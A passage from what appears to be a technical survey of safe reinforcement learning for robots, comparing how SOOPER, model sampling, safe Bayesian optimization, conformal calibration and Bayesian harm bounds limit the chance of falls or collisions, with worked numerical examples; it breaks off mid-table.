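With noise, the printed rule can let the expected cost exceed the limit, because the running total includes costs already incurred but leaves out risks that the robot took and survived. Suppose that the model is perfect, the fallback policy is to stand still, standing still never causes a fall, each trotting step causes one with probability 0.01, and the limit is 0.03. Before each step until the robot falls, the cost so far is 0 and the future cost of one more trotting step is 0.0099, so the rule allows the step. The robot keeps trotting and falls within 500 steps with probability 0.993. Its expected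 discounted cost is about 0.5, far above the limit.

SAILR's rule would block the first trotting step in this example because the step's advantage of 0.0099 exceeds any threshold compatible with the limit. A program could also safely budget by adding up the discounted advantages of the actions it takes and switching to the fallback policy before the sum reaches χ minus that policy's expected cost at the start.

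Wendl and colleagues also aim to make the robot rely less on its fallback policy over time. In simulated practice, an episode ends whenever the fallback policy would take over, and the learning policy receives the lowest plausible reward that the fallback policy would have earned from there. The learning policy therefore learns to avoid interventions when it can earn more by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states helps collect data that narrow the error ranges, so the robot needs the fallback policy less often. They prove that the average shortfall in reward per episode goes to zero under the same assumptions as the safety theorem.

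### Checking a policy against many sampled models

ActSafe, a 2025 method by As and colleagues, also guards against the worst plausible model. It explores without regard to reward before turning to the task, so its reward can be poor in early episodes. Vignola and colleagues note that its practical version replaces the search for the worst model with heuristics, so the theoretical guarantee no longer holds.

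Their own method draws M complete models at random from the Gaussian process before training. As data arrive, the program moves any part of a sampled model that lies outside the confidence range to the edge of the range. It then looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

expected cost under model m ≤ χ − Δ_r, for all m from 1 to M

If one sampled model is within a distance r of the true dynamics everywhere, the true expected cost can exceed that model's by at most

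Δ_r = r · √d · T² · C_max/σ_w

where T is the episode length and C_max the largest cost of a step. Subtracting Δ_r from the limit in advance therefore keeps the true expected cost within χ. This check evaluates the whole policy, including risks that a robot might survive, so it does not have the gap in SOOPER's running budget.

The guarantee holds for all episodes together with probability at least 1 − 2ω. One ω covers the chance that the true dynamics leave the confidence range, and the other covers the chance that no sampled model is close enough. To limit the second chance to ω, the program needs

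M ≥ ln ω / ln(1 − exp(−d · (B²/2 + φ)))

A random function drawn from the Gaussian process stays within r of zero everywhere with probability e^(−φ), where φ is the small-ball exponent. For φ = 3, this probability is about 5%.

With four state variables, B = 2, φ = 3 and ω = 0.05, the exponent is 4 × (2 + 3) = 20. A single sampled model is guaranteed to be close enough with a probability of only about 2 in a billion, so the program needs about 1.5 billion models. Other settings change the number as follows:

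| Change | Models needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 billion |
| Confidence parameter ω of 0.0005 instead of 0.05 | 3.7 billion |
| Five state variables instead of four | 220 billion |
| Seven state variables | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| B = 4 instead of 2 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

The formula requires far more than 1.5 billion models for a long episode. With 500 steps, costs of at most 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, Δ_r is 5 million times r, so reducing Δ_r to 0.01 requires r = 2 × 10⁻⁹. If each state variable's prior standard deviation is 1, φ is then at least 20, and the formula requires more than 10³⁹ models.

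Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can require a large number of models because it covers a very general class of systems. They report that far fewer suffice in practice.

### The assumptions behind both theorems

SOOPER and the sampling method make similar assumptions, although the sampling method needs fewer of them for safety:

| Assumption | SOOPER | Sampling method |
|---|---|---|
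| Noise | Gaussian and independent from step to step | The same |
| Complexity | Known bound B on the complexity of the dynamics | Known bound B on the complexity of their difference from a prior model |
| Smoothness | Known limits on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost change | Needed for the result on reward, not for safety |
| Safe start | A fallback policy that stays within the limit under every initially plausible model | At least one policy that does so with room to spare |

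Engineers can test the noise assumption at least roughly on recorded steps, and both papers say the assumption can be relaxed somewhat to allow more general noise. The initial policy is safe only if the initial set of models contains the true dynamics, and whether it does again depends on B.

B is an upper bound on a function's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm. A Gaussian process uses a kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the values at two points are related. The functions it can describe are built by adding together smooth bumps with the kernel's shape, centred at different points. The norm measures how much of this building a function requires, so it is small for a low, gently varying function and large for one with tall peaks or sudden changes.

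For example, if the kernel gives two nearby points a correlation of 0.99, a function that changes by 1 between them must have a norm of at least 7.1. Setting B = 2 assumes that the function changes by at most 0.28 between those points. That assumption may be false if the floor has a narrow wet patch where the robot's foot suddenly slides.

Data can show that the norm bound B is too small, but never that it is large enough. If no recorded step landed on the wet patch, the records look the same as records from a dry floor, and a function with a small norm fits them well. Another function can match it at every recorded point but have a narrow spike between points that makes its norm arbitrarily large. More data shrink the gaps where such a spike could be, but in a continuous space some gaps always remain.

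The calculated ranges also depend on B. If B is too small, the model's uncertainty is too low where it has no data, and the worst plausible model may be safer than the real system.

### When engineers guess the bound

Safe Bayesian optimization has used the same confidence ranges for longer, and it offers evidence of what happens when B is a guess. Typically, an engineer tunes a controller by trying different settings on a real machine. SafeOpt, introduced in 2015, starts from settings known to be safe and tries a new setting only if the lower end of that setting's predicted performance range is above a safety threshold.

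Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretical multiplier with a heuristic, often a constant of 2. The substitution removes the guarantee, and in their simulations the true function left the range even in fairly benign cases. They then built a version that calculates the multiplier from a modern formula, and it stayed safe as long as it received a valid bound on the norm.

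Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that significant safety violations returned when the norm bound B was invalid. They conclude that engineers currently cannot reliably derive B from what they normally know about a machine. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), SafeOpt has no formal guarantee for any fixed value of B because B is hard to choose.

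Setting B very high is also impractical. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that too high a bound makes the method overly conservative, while too low a bound can lead to unsafe trials, so it estimates the norm from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm using randomly sampled functions and proves a safety theorem for the resulting algorithm. But as Vignola and colleagues point out, guarantees from sampled scenarios hold under the distribution that produced the samples. The engineer then has to justify an assumption about which functions are likely instead of one about B.

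Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, an alternative that bases safety only on a limit L on how fast performance can change as the settings change and a limit on the measurement noise. Suppose a tested setting scored 5, the noise is at most 0.5, the safety threshold is 3 and L is 10 per unit. The true score was at least 4.5, so every setting within 0.15 units is safe. Data cannot verify L, for the same reason they cannot verify B. But an engineer may be able to derive L from the machine's mechanics or a detailed simulation, because it has a physical meaning. In Fiedler and colleagues' simulated tests, LoSBO stayed safe and performed well compared with other versions of SafeOpt.

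### Small ensembles in practice

The experiments with SOOPER and the sampling method used far fewer models than the theory requires. Vignola and colleagues sampled 30 models for their Gaussian-process tests. With the modest settings above, their formula guarantees a probability of only about 6 in 100 million that at least one of the 30 is close enough.

These tests covered two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart. The method kept the estimated cost within the limit in every episode over five training runs. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks, so even a small set of models was useful. The main tests drew each simulated step independently, which the theory does not cover. In a separate comparison, the version covered by the theory also had no violations, while a version that redrew its models after each episode had small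 violations on the cart task.

Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets, so both groups used ensembles of neural networks for harder tasks. Vignola and colleagues used five networks and checked the policy against each one. They state that this version "does not inherit the GP theorems". There is no guarantee that at least one of the five networks is close to the true dynamics everywhere.

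On five tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained policies under altered dynamics, then continued training them in the correct simulator. Of the methods compared, which included SAILR, only SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks. On each task, its reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that met the limit. SOOPER also stayed within the limit when it controlled a simulated cart from camera images.

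Vignola and colleagues report that on another five simulated tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a four-legged robot, their method stayed within the limit in every episode and earned more reward than SOOPER. They ran it 25 times per task, using five different starting models. In the cart task, an ensemble of five networks was enough, and larger ensembles left a wider safety margin but earned slightly less reward.

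Both groups then trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around tyres to a goal, making 60 decisions per second. SOOPER started from a policy trained in a simulator and roughly doubled its reward during training, while the measured cost stayed within the limit. The sampling method first learned from 25,000 real steps recorded with a safe but mediocre policy, then trained for 75 episodes in each of three runs. Its average cost stayed within the limit, and a version that used only the average critic had higher costs.

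The race-car results are averages over three or five runs, so single episodes may have exceeded the limit. Even if all 225 episodes of the sampling method had used the same policy and stayed below the limit, the counting bound on the failure probability would be 1.3% at 95% confidence. The trials are good evidence that the method works on this car, but there were too few to rule out rare failures.

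### Expected cost and the chance of failure

Both theorems limit expected cost, and Vignola and colleagues stress that individual episodes can exceed that limit. In their race-car experiment, the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. An expected cost of 15 could mean a cost of 150 in one episode out of ten and zero in the others.

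SAILR's cost is a failure signal, so its inequality bounds a discounted failure probability. SOOPER's theorem also discounts costs. The sampling method sums costs over a fixed episode length without discounting, so it would bound the undiscounted failure probability if the cost were 1 only at the first failure.

*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) bounds the probability that a robot leaves the safe region within K steps. It uses a barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and negative outside. The robot may only take actions for which the expected next value of h is at least κ times the current value. The bound also requires a limit on how much h varies randomly from step to step.

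Suppose h starts at 1, κ is 1, and h has a standard deviation of at most 0.01 per step. Over 500 steps, an earlier theorem that uses only the range of h gives an exit probability of at most 25%. Kaypak and colleagues' new theorem also uses the fact that large Gaussian disturbances are rare, and lowers the bound to about 0.06%. But if κ is 0.99, h may shrink to 0.7% of its starting value over 500 steps, and both bounds are above 99%.

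This bound applies to the event an engineer wants to prevent, but its conditions are also hard to verify. The method learns both the barrier function h and the dynamics with neural networks. The theorem requires the true dynamics to satisfy the condition on h at every step, and the region where the learned h is positive must lie inside the truly safe region.

### Shielding longer manoeuvres

Some methods reject dangerous behaviour without either a model of the dynamics or a fallback policy. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, work with options, which are manoeuvres of several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. Rules written by the designer give the probability that each single step is safe. A critic learns from recorded steps how likely the whole option is to finish safely:

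P(option safe) = E[p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T]

Here p₁ to p_T are the safety probabilities of the option's steps. The critic learns this product one step at a time, much as an ordinary safety critic does. Each option has its own fixed rule for choosing steps, so its safety does not change when the policy that selects options changes. The critic can therefore reuse data from any earlier policy, just as a critic for a fixed fallback policy can.

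The shield multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the policy chooses evenly between two options with safety probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The shield changes the choice to 36% and 64%, which reduces the chance of a violation from 30% to 24%. The shield makes safer options more likely, but it does not enforce a limit on the chance of a violation. If both options had a safety probability of 0.5, it would change nothing, and the chance of a violation would stay at 50%.

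Ascari and colleagues prove that the recursion for option safety has a single solution and reaches it after a limited number of exact updates. Their theorem does not bound the number of violations or the critic's error after training on limited data.

They tested the method over ten training runs in a simulated city where a car had to avoid pedestrians. On a map where the car sometimes repeated its previous action by accident, a critic trained in advance reduced violations by 98% compared with a shield that looked only one step ahead, while a critic that learned alongside the policy reduced them by 75%. The difference may be because a critic offers less protection while it is still learning. The tests used correct safety rules and noise-free sensors, so they do not show how the shield would perform if the sensors missed a pedestrian.

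## Calibrating a critic on held-out data

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that, unlike the calibrated models above, needs no assumptions about the dynamics or the critic. The engineer runs the policy, compares the critic's estimates with what happened, and uses the errors to set a safety margin or an alarm threshold. The guarantee holds for any critic, even one that outputs random numbers, but a poor critic leads to a threshold so conservative that the robot can do very little.

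### Exchangeability and split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, starts with n cases that were not used to train the critic. The engineer gives each case a score that rises with the critic's error, such as the amount by which it overestimated safety. A new case then arrives whose score is not yet known.

The method assumes that these n + 1 cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent runs of one fixed policy under the same conditions meet this assumption, but successive steps of a single run do not, because a stumble makes trouble at the next step more likely.

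If the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The probability that it exceeds the k-th lowest held-out score is therefore at most 1 − k/(n + 1). To keep this probability within a chosen error rate ρ (rho), the engineer uses

k = (n + 1)(1 − ρ), rounded up

With 99 held-out cases and ρ = 0.05, k is 95. The engineer takes the 95th lowest score as the threshold, and the new score exceeds it with probability at most 5%.

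This 5% is an average over random draws of both the held-out cases and the new case. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) point out in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* that the true error rate for a particular set of held-out cases can be above or below the target. By the formula they use, about 1 in 20 sets of 99 held-out cases gives a threshold with a true error rate above 9%.

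When failures are rare, a predictor can have a low error rate over all episodes and still miss every failure. If a robot falls in 3% of its episodes, always predicting "no fall" is correct 97% of the time and meets a 95% target. An engineer who wants an alarm that catches falls has to calibrate it on episodes in which the robot fell.

### An alarm for spilled rice

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) does this with a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice. A world model, a network that predicts the results of planned movements, estimates the probability that the next movement will spill more than five grains.

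The camera images cannot show whether the bottle is full. Before calibration, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A second model, which also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger, made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

Kim and colleagues recorded 50 spills and, for each, the highest spill probability that the model had predicted for the movement responsible. An alarm stops the arm when the predicted probability reaches a threshold. They chose ρ = 0.12, which sets this threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 recorded predictions. A new spill has at most a 6 in 51 chance, about 11.8%, of getting a prediction below the threshold and so raising no alarm.

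They then tested each model on 50 full bottles and 50 empty ones:

| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | 2% | 24% |
| Full bottles that spilled | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottles that the arm was allowed to pour | 18% | 60% |

Seven spills in 50 trials are consistent with a true spill rate of 12%. Both models missed the same number of spills, but the camera-only model also stopped the arm for 82% of the empty bottles. Calibration limits missed alarms even when the model is poor, but the number of false alarms depends on how well the model can tell dangerous movements from safe ones.

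For an alarm that catches at least 95% of failures, ρ is 0.05 and the formula for k requires at least 19 recorded failures. With exactly 19, the threshold is the lowest of the 19 predictions. With fewer, only an alarm that always sounds satisfies the guarantee. Catching at least 99% of failures requires at least 99 recorded failures, and 99.9% requires at least 999.

With only 19 recorded failures, the alarm catches 95% of failures on average over possible calibration sets, but 38% of those sets give an alarm that misses more than 5%, and 14% give one that misses more than 10%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that a particular alarm misses at most 5% of failures needs 59 recorded failures, by the same formula that bounds a failure rate after a test with no failures.

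### From missed alarms to failure probability

An alarm that misses at most 5% of failures does not imply a failure probability of 5%. The two are connected by the base rate, which is how often the robot would fail without the alarm:

P(failure without an alarm) = P(failure) × P(no alarm, given a failure)

Calibration limits only the last factor. If the robot would fall in 10% of its episodes, it falls without an alarm in at most 0.5% of all episodes. If it would fall in every episode, the limit is 5%.

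The rice experiment is close to that extreme. Kim and colleagues had trained the arm's policy to spill, so nearly every full bottle would have spilled without the alarm, and the alarm's miss rate was also the share of full bottles that spilled. If half of the bottles in a kitchen were empty, the same alarm would let about 7% of all bottles spill.

The engineer therefore needs a separate bound on the base rate, for example from counting failures, and needs to know how well the fallback policy works after an alarm. Stopping the arm will reliably prevent a spill, but a robot that is already tipping over may fall anyway. Suppose the robot falls without an alarm in 0.5% of episodes, raises an alarm in another 20%, and still falls after one alarm in 20. Its total failure probability is then 1.5%, of which 1 percentage point comes from falls that the fallback policy failed to prevent.

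Calibration takes many episodes when failures are rare. A robot that falls once in 10,000 episodes needs about 190,000 episodes to produce 19 falls. Pushing the robot over in a laboratory would produce falls faster, but those falls are exchangeable with future natural falls only if the critic's scores have the same distribution for both.

### Five calibrated filters on a highway

Tabbara and colleagues calibrated a safety filter that decides at each step whether a simulated car keeps its normal driving policy or switches to a learned safe one. The car has to overtake a vehicle while another approaches from the opposite direction. The critic estimates the smallest safety margin the car will have if the safe policy takes over, not the probability of failure. The margin is ten times the distance to a collision or to the edge of the road. It is at most 10, and zero or less means a violation.

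They trained five critics, each with its own safe policy, that differed only in their random initial weights. For calibration, they took one state from each of 10,000 simulated runs, let the safe policy drive from there, and recorded how much the critic had overestimated the margin. The filter subtracts the resulting correction from every later estimate and switches to the safe policy if the result is not positive. With ρ = 0.06, 50 test runs per filter gave these results:

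| Filter | Correction | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% |
| Critic 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Critic 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Critic 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Critic 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Critic 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| All five | – | 4% |

Conformal calibration of a single critic guarantees that the true margin is at least as large as the corrected estimate with a probability of at least 94%. This probability is over the draw of the calibration states and one new state. The guarantee doesn't usefully limit the probability of a crash during a run, because a run can last 200 steps. Adding up an error probability of at most 6% per step gives a bound of 12, and a probability can never exceed 1 anyway.

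The critic with the largest correction had the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that a large correction makes the safe policy take over early, in states it rarely encountered during training and handles badly. Extra caution can therefore make the car less safe by changing which states it visits.

Another theoretical problem is that the combined filter lets the car drive normally if any of the five corrected estimates is positive, so one overestimate is enough to cause a mistake. The probability that at least one of the five is an overestimate could be as high as 30%. In the tests, the combined filter still did about as well as the best single critic, since the difference between 4% and 2% is one run in 50.

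Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the calibrated filter may violate exchangeability, since it changes how the car drives. The calibrated correction still helps the engineer build a better filter, but they bound the failure probability by freezing the whole system and counting violations in fresh runs. This guarantee covers complete runs from randomly drawn starting states. They derive it from conformal prediction, but it gives the same limit as the Clopper–Pearson bound. Two violations in 50 fresh runs would bound the failure probability at 12.1% with 95% confidence.

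### Conformal reachability

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) calibrates predictions of the path to get a guarantee for a whole run without multiplying single-step errors. A network predicts the system's state after each of the next K steps under a fixed policy. Calibration on 1,000 recorded runs puts a region around each predicted state, wide enough that a new run stays inside all K regions with a probability of at least 90%. If none of the regions contains an unsafe state, the starting state passes the check.

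They then check N = 2,000 new starting states. If a share v of them passes, their theorem gives

P(safe for K steps) ≥ (v − √(ln(2/ω) / 2N)) · (1 − ρ) · (1 − ω)

This probability covers the draw of the starting state, chance in the dynamics, and the possibility that the 2,000 sampled states are unrepresentative.

With the paper's settings of ρ = 0.1 and ω = 0.05, the result cannot exceed 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 82.9%, even if every starting state passes. The upper bound on failure is therefore at least 17.1%. If none of the 1,000 calibration runs had a violation, counting violations would bound the failure probability at 0.3% with 95% confidence. A smaller ρ would narrow this gap but widen the tube. Unlike the count, the tube identifies the starting states for which safety is in doubt, and its width can guide training.

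The theorem also requires the tube to contain the run with 90% probability from every starting state, but split conformal calibration ensures this only on average over starting states. The safe alternative is to add the two failure probabilities, that the starting state does not pass and that the run leaves the tube. This lowers the best possible result only slightly, from 82.9% to 82.6%, but if only half of the states pass, it lowers the result from about 40% to 35%.

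The straightforward approach divides ρ equally among the K steps, so a long tube needs many calibration runs. With 1,000 runs, the error rate per step cannot be set below 1/1,001. If ρ = 0.1, the tube can therefore cover at most 100 steps, and a 500-step walking episode would need 4,999 runs. The alternative is to give each run a single score, its largest weighted error at any step. Ma and colleagues tried both approaches and got mostly the same results.

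They also trained policies to keep the tube away from unsafe states, and compared them with policies from five other algorithms on seven simulated tasks. When balancing a pole on a cart, their policy had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while no other policy had one beyond 20 steps. On the drone tasks, some of the other policies had similarly strong guarantees, but only because the drone had learned to stay almost in place.

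### Limiting harm from a decision

A different use of held-out data bounds the probability of acting and doing harm. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, consider a decision maker who must choose whether to treat a new person, such as a patient, when the outcome is either good or bad. Treatment harms people who would have done well without it but do badly with it. The method guarantees that

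P(the person receives treatment and it harms them) ≤ ρ

This probability is over the labelled data from earlier people and the draw of the new person. It is an overall rate, so it needs no separate base rate. With ρ = 0.1, treatment harms at most 100 of 1,000 new people on average.

To decide about a newcomer, the program goes through a held-out set of earlier people. It counts those whom treatment may harm and whom the model ranks as at least as suitable for treatment as the newcomer. It then calculates

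p = (1 + that count) / (1 + number of held-out people)

and recommends treatment if p is at most ρ. If the count is 12 among 199 people, p is 13/200, or 6.5%, and the newcomer receives treatment at a limit of 10%.

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment, so Jin and Egami count every treated person who did badly, and every untreated person who did well, as possibly harmed. This can only raise the count, so the guarantee stays valid. To limit the overcount, the program uses only the treated or only the untreated people of each type, whichever group is predicted to contain fewer possibly harmed people.

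The guarantee holds exactly if the data come from a randomized trial, however inaccurate the model is. But it doesn't limit the share of treated people who are harmed. If only 15% of people are treated, the treatment could harm two thirds of them without exceeding a limit of 10% of the whole population. Treating a random 10% of people would also satisfy the guarantee, so the method's usefulness again depends on the model's accuracy.

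Jin and Egami tested the method in four simulated settings with 500 to 2,000 labelled people, repeating each test 200 times. They made harm as common as the observable data allowed. Both versions of their method kept the harm rate close to the 10% limit. Three other methods far exceeded the limit, including one that used the same kind of estimates without calibration.

For a robot, the equivalent of harm would be taking a long stride and falling when the careful gait would have kept it upright. Jin and Egami's guarantee covers one such decision at a time, but a walking robot makes hundreds in a row, and each affects the next.

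### Why retraining breaks the guarantee

All these methods calibrate for one fixed policy. After a policy update, the robot may fall in new ways, and its new falls are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones.

The change is likely to be in the dangerous direction if the update uses the same critic. Suppose the recorded falls all came from long strides, which the critic rated at 0.3 or higher, and the engineer set the alarm threshold at 0.3. The update then teaches the robot to avoid actions with high ratings. Most of the remaining falls will come from actions the critic wrongly rates as safe, such as a quick turn rated at 0.05, and the alarm will miss them all. Reweighting the old cases by density ratios can correct for a known shift, but not for kinds of falls that are missing from the data.

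Recalibrating after every update would restore the guarantee. For an alarm that catches 95% of failures on average, 1,000 updates would require 19,000 recorded falls. The engineer also has to keep the calibration runs out of the critic's training data. Otherwise the critic will have unusually small errors on those runs, and the threshold will be too lenient.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès proposed a method in 2021 that keeps working when the data change. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the safety margin after each step according to whether the last prediction was wrong. It replaces the fixed error rate ρ with a working value ρₜ and updates it by the rule

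ρₜ₊₁ = ρₜ + λ · (ρ − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction at step t was wrong even with the margin, and 0 otherwise. The step size λ sets how fast the method adjusts. An error lowers ρₜ, which widens the margin, while a correct prediction raises ρₜ slightly and narrows it.

For any sequence of data, exchangeable or not, the share of errors over T steps differs from ρ by at most

(max(ρ₁, 1 − ρ₁) + λ) / (λT)

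Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, applied this rule to a safety filter with ρ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. If ρₜ also starts at 0.2, the share of errors after T steps differs from 0.2 by at most 17/T. After 1,000 steps, the share is at most 21.7%. After 21 steps, the bound is still above 100%, so it does not rule out that every prediction was wrong.

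Errors can also cluster later. Each step without an error raises ρₜ by 0.01, so after 80 such steps it reaches 1 and the margin disappears. Each error lowers ρₜ by only 0.04, so if conditions suddenly change, the filter can make about 25 errors in a row before the margin is large enough to rule out another.

A long-run average error rate is therefore a poor measure of catastrophic failure, because a robot that predicts correctly for 999 steps and then falls has an error rate of only 0.1%.

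This filter records an error, which is not the same as a failure, when the critic's estimate for one step is too high compared with a value calculated mostly from its own estimate for the next step. If the critic overrates safety by the same amount at both steps, the two values nearly agree and the filter records no error. Huriot and colleagues therefore describe their result as a soft safety guarantee. It limits how often the normal policy's actions lead to a low learned safety value, but it does not certify that the safe policy is actually safe.

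They compared the adaptive filter with one that used a fixed threshold in a task where a simulated car drives to goals among obstacles. Each filter had 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Filter | Steps with a negative safety value | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, ρ = 0.5 | 54 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive, ρ = 0.1 | 20 | 0.8 |

The adaptive filter reduced unsafe steps by up to a factor of seven, with a modest drop in goals reached. Unsafe steps are again those that the learned critic rated as unsafe, and the table does not include collisions. In a simpler driving task with random disturbances in speed and steering that were absent from training, the adaptive filter reduced unsafe steps from 3.4 to 2.4 in runs of about 600 steps.

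### Guarantees for each state and for all states

Conformal guarantees hold on average over all cases, so performance can still be poor in a small group. If 10% of a robot's falls happen on wet floors, an alarm that misses 5% of all falls could miss half of those on wet floors.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, prove bounds that do not average over states. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a type of guarantee that has both a confidence level and an error limit.) They assume that the engineer knows the dynamics exactly, except for random disturbances such as gusts of wind, and has M recorded disturbances. A program then searches for a region within the safe states that the system would not leave under any of the recorded disturbances. The guarantee limits the probability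 q that a new disturbance pushes the system out of the region, and it comes in two forms:

- **For each state.** For any one state chosen in advance, the limit holds with confidence 1 − ω over the recorded disturbances.
- **For all states at once.** With confidence 1 − ω, the limit holds for every state in the region.

Under the weaker form, every set of recorded disturbances could give a false bound for some state, as long as the bound for any given state is rarely false. A robot passes through many states, and nobody knows in advance which. Even for a fixed list of 500 states with ω = 0.001, the probability that at least one bound is false could be as high as 50%. Wu and colleagues therefore use the weaker form only for a single step. The stronger form extends to k steps, with the system staying in the region with probability at least (1 − q)^k.

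Surprisingly, the stronger form can need less data. If the program describes the region with m adjustable coefficients, the required numbers of disturbances are

for each state: M ≥ (5/q) · (ln(4/ω) + m · ln(40/q))

for all states: M ≥ (2/q) · (ln(1/ω) + m)

With q = 0.01, ω = 0.001 and a fourth-degree polynomial in two variables, which has 15 coefficients, these come to about 66,000 and 4,400 disturbances. The second number is smaller because its theorem covers only functions that are linear in their coefficients and requires the program to find the best solution. The other theorem also covers more complicated functions and locally optimal solutions.

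With these settings, the system stays safe for five steps with a probability of at least 95%, at 99.9% confidence. Over 500 steps, the guaranteed probability of staying safe drops to 0.7%. Guaranteeing a failure probability below 3% over 500 steps requires a q of about 0.00006, which takes about 720,000 disturbances. A robot that records one disturbance per step would collect them in about 1,440 episodes. Counting gives the same 3% limit at 95% confidence after only 99 episodes without a fall, but that limit is on the average failure probability over starting states, while this one would hold from every state in the region.

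The program may also fail to find a region. For a model of a jet engine, the region was empty for every q up to 0.99. Wu and colleagues then used a less strict method, which limits the average effect of the disturbances instead of checking each one. It gave a bound for each state, but only for one step. Both methods assume that the disturbances have the same distribution in every state, which would be false for a floor with one slippery patch.

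## Bayesian bounds on the probability of harm

A Bayesian guardrail can start without runs of the policy in use, which conformal calibration needs, and without recorded falls, which an alarm for falls needs. It keeps a set of theories about the world, weights them by how well they predicted the data so far, and blocks an action if any theory that is still plausible predicts too high a probability of harm.

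Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive an upper bound on the probability of harm in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They compare the candidate theories to a committee in which one member is right but nobody knows which. If all the theories fit the data equally well, the highest harm probability that any member predicts is at least as high as the true one. A majority vote doesn't guarantee this, because the member who is right may be in the minority. Usually some theories fit much better than others, and the mathematical problem is to decide when a theory that fits worse can safely be ignored.

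### Why the true theory stays plausible

Each theory assigns a probability to every possible series of observations and a probability of harm to every action the agent might propose. The engineer gives theory i a prior probability P(i). By Bayes' rule, its posterior probability P(i | data) is proportional to P(i) times the probability that theory i assigned to the data.

Let i\* be the true theory. Its posterior can fall through bad luck, when something happens that the true theory rated unlikely and a rival rated likely. To show that large falls are rare, Bengio and colleagues track W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. After a new observation z, Bayes' rule gives

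W_new = W_old · P_mix(z) / P_true(z)

Let P_true(z) be the probability the true theory assigns to z, and P_mix(z) the average of the probabilities all the theories assign to z, weighted by their posteriors. Observing z multiplies W by P_mix(z)/P_true(z). Since z occurs with probability P_true(z), the denominator cancels when we average over z, leaving the sum of P_mix(z), which is at most 1. The expected value of W after the next observation is therefore at most its current value, whatever the earlier observations were.

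Ville's inequality states that a positive quantity with this property has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. If the chance were higher, a gambler could buy at the start, sell at that level, and make money on average from a price that never rises on average. Applied to W, the inequality gives Proposition 4.2:

P( P(i\* | data) ≥ δ · P(i\*) at all times ) ≥ 1 − δ

(Here δ is a chance of error, like ω in the earlier bounds, and has no connection with the trust region.)

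If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, then with probability at least 95% its posterior never falls below 0.0005. The observations need not be independent, so the policy may change any number of times. The bound holds across all updates at once, so the engineer does not have to divide δ among them.

The limit cannot be improved in general. Suppose there are only two theories, and the true one has a prior probability of 0.01. The first observation has a probability of 5% under the true theory and 100% under its rival, and the two theories make the same predictions from then on. The true theory's posterior falls to 0.000505 after the first observation and stays there.

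### Two bounds on harm

Proposition 4.3 follows almost immediately. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every action and at all times,

P(harm | i\*) ≤ max over i of P(i | data) · P(harm | i) / (δ · P(i\*))

For the true theory, the numerator is its posterior times the true harm probability. Dividing by δ · P(i\*), which is no larger than that posterior, gives at least the true harm probability, and taking the maximum over theories can only raise the result. In the example, this division multiplies the numerator by 2,000. Even when the true theory's posterior is close to 1, an action with a harm probability of 0.001 gets a bound of about 2, which is vacuous because probabilities can't exceed 1.

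The stronger result discards implausible theories instead of inflating the estimates. Rank the theories by posterior, and keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. (This α is a cutoff, not the penalty weight from the safety critic.) Proposition 4.4 states that if α < δ · P(i\*), the set of kept theories, S, contains the true one at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds because the combined posterior is never more than 1. Proposition 4.5 is then the committee argument applied to S:

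P(harm | i\*) ≤ max over i in S of P(harm | i)

In the example, α must be below 0.0005. Suppose every theory started with a prior of at least 0.01, and a robot considers a long stride when four theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Dusty floor | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Damp floor | 0.0099 | 0.02 |
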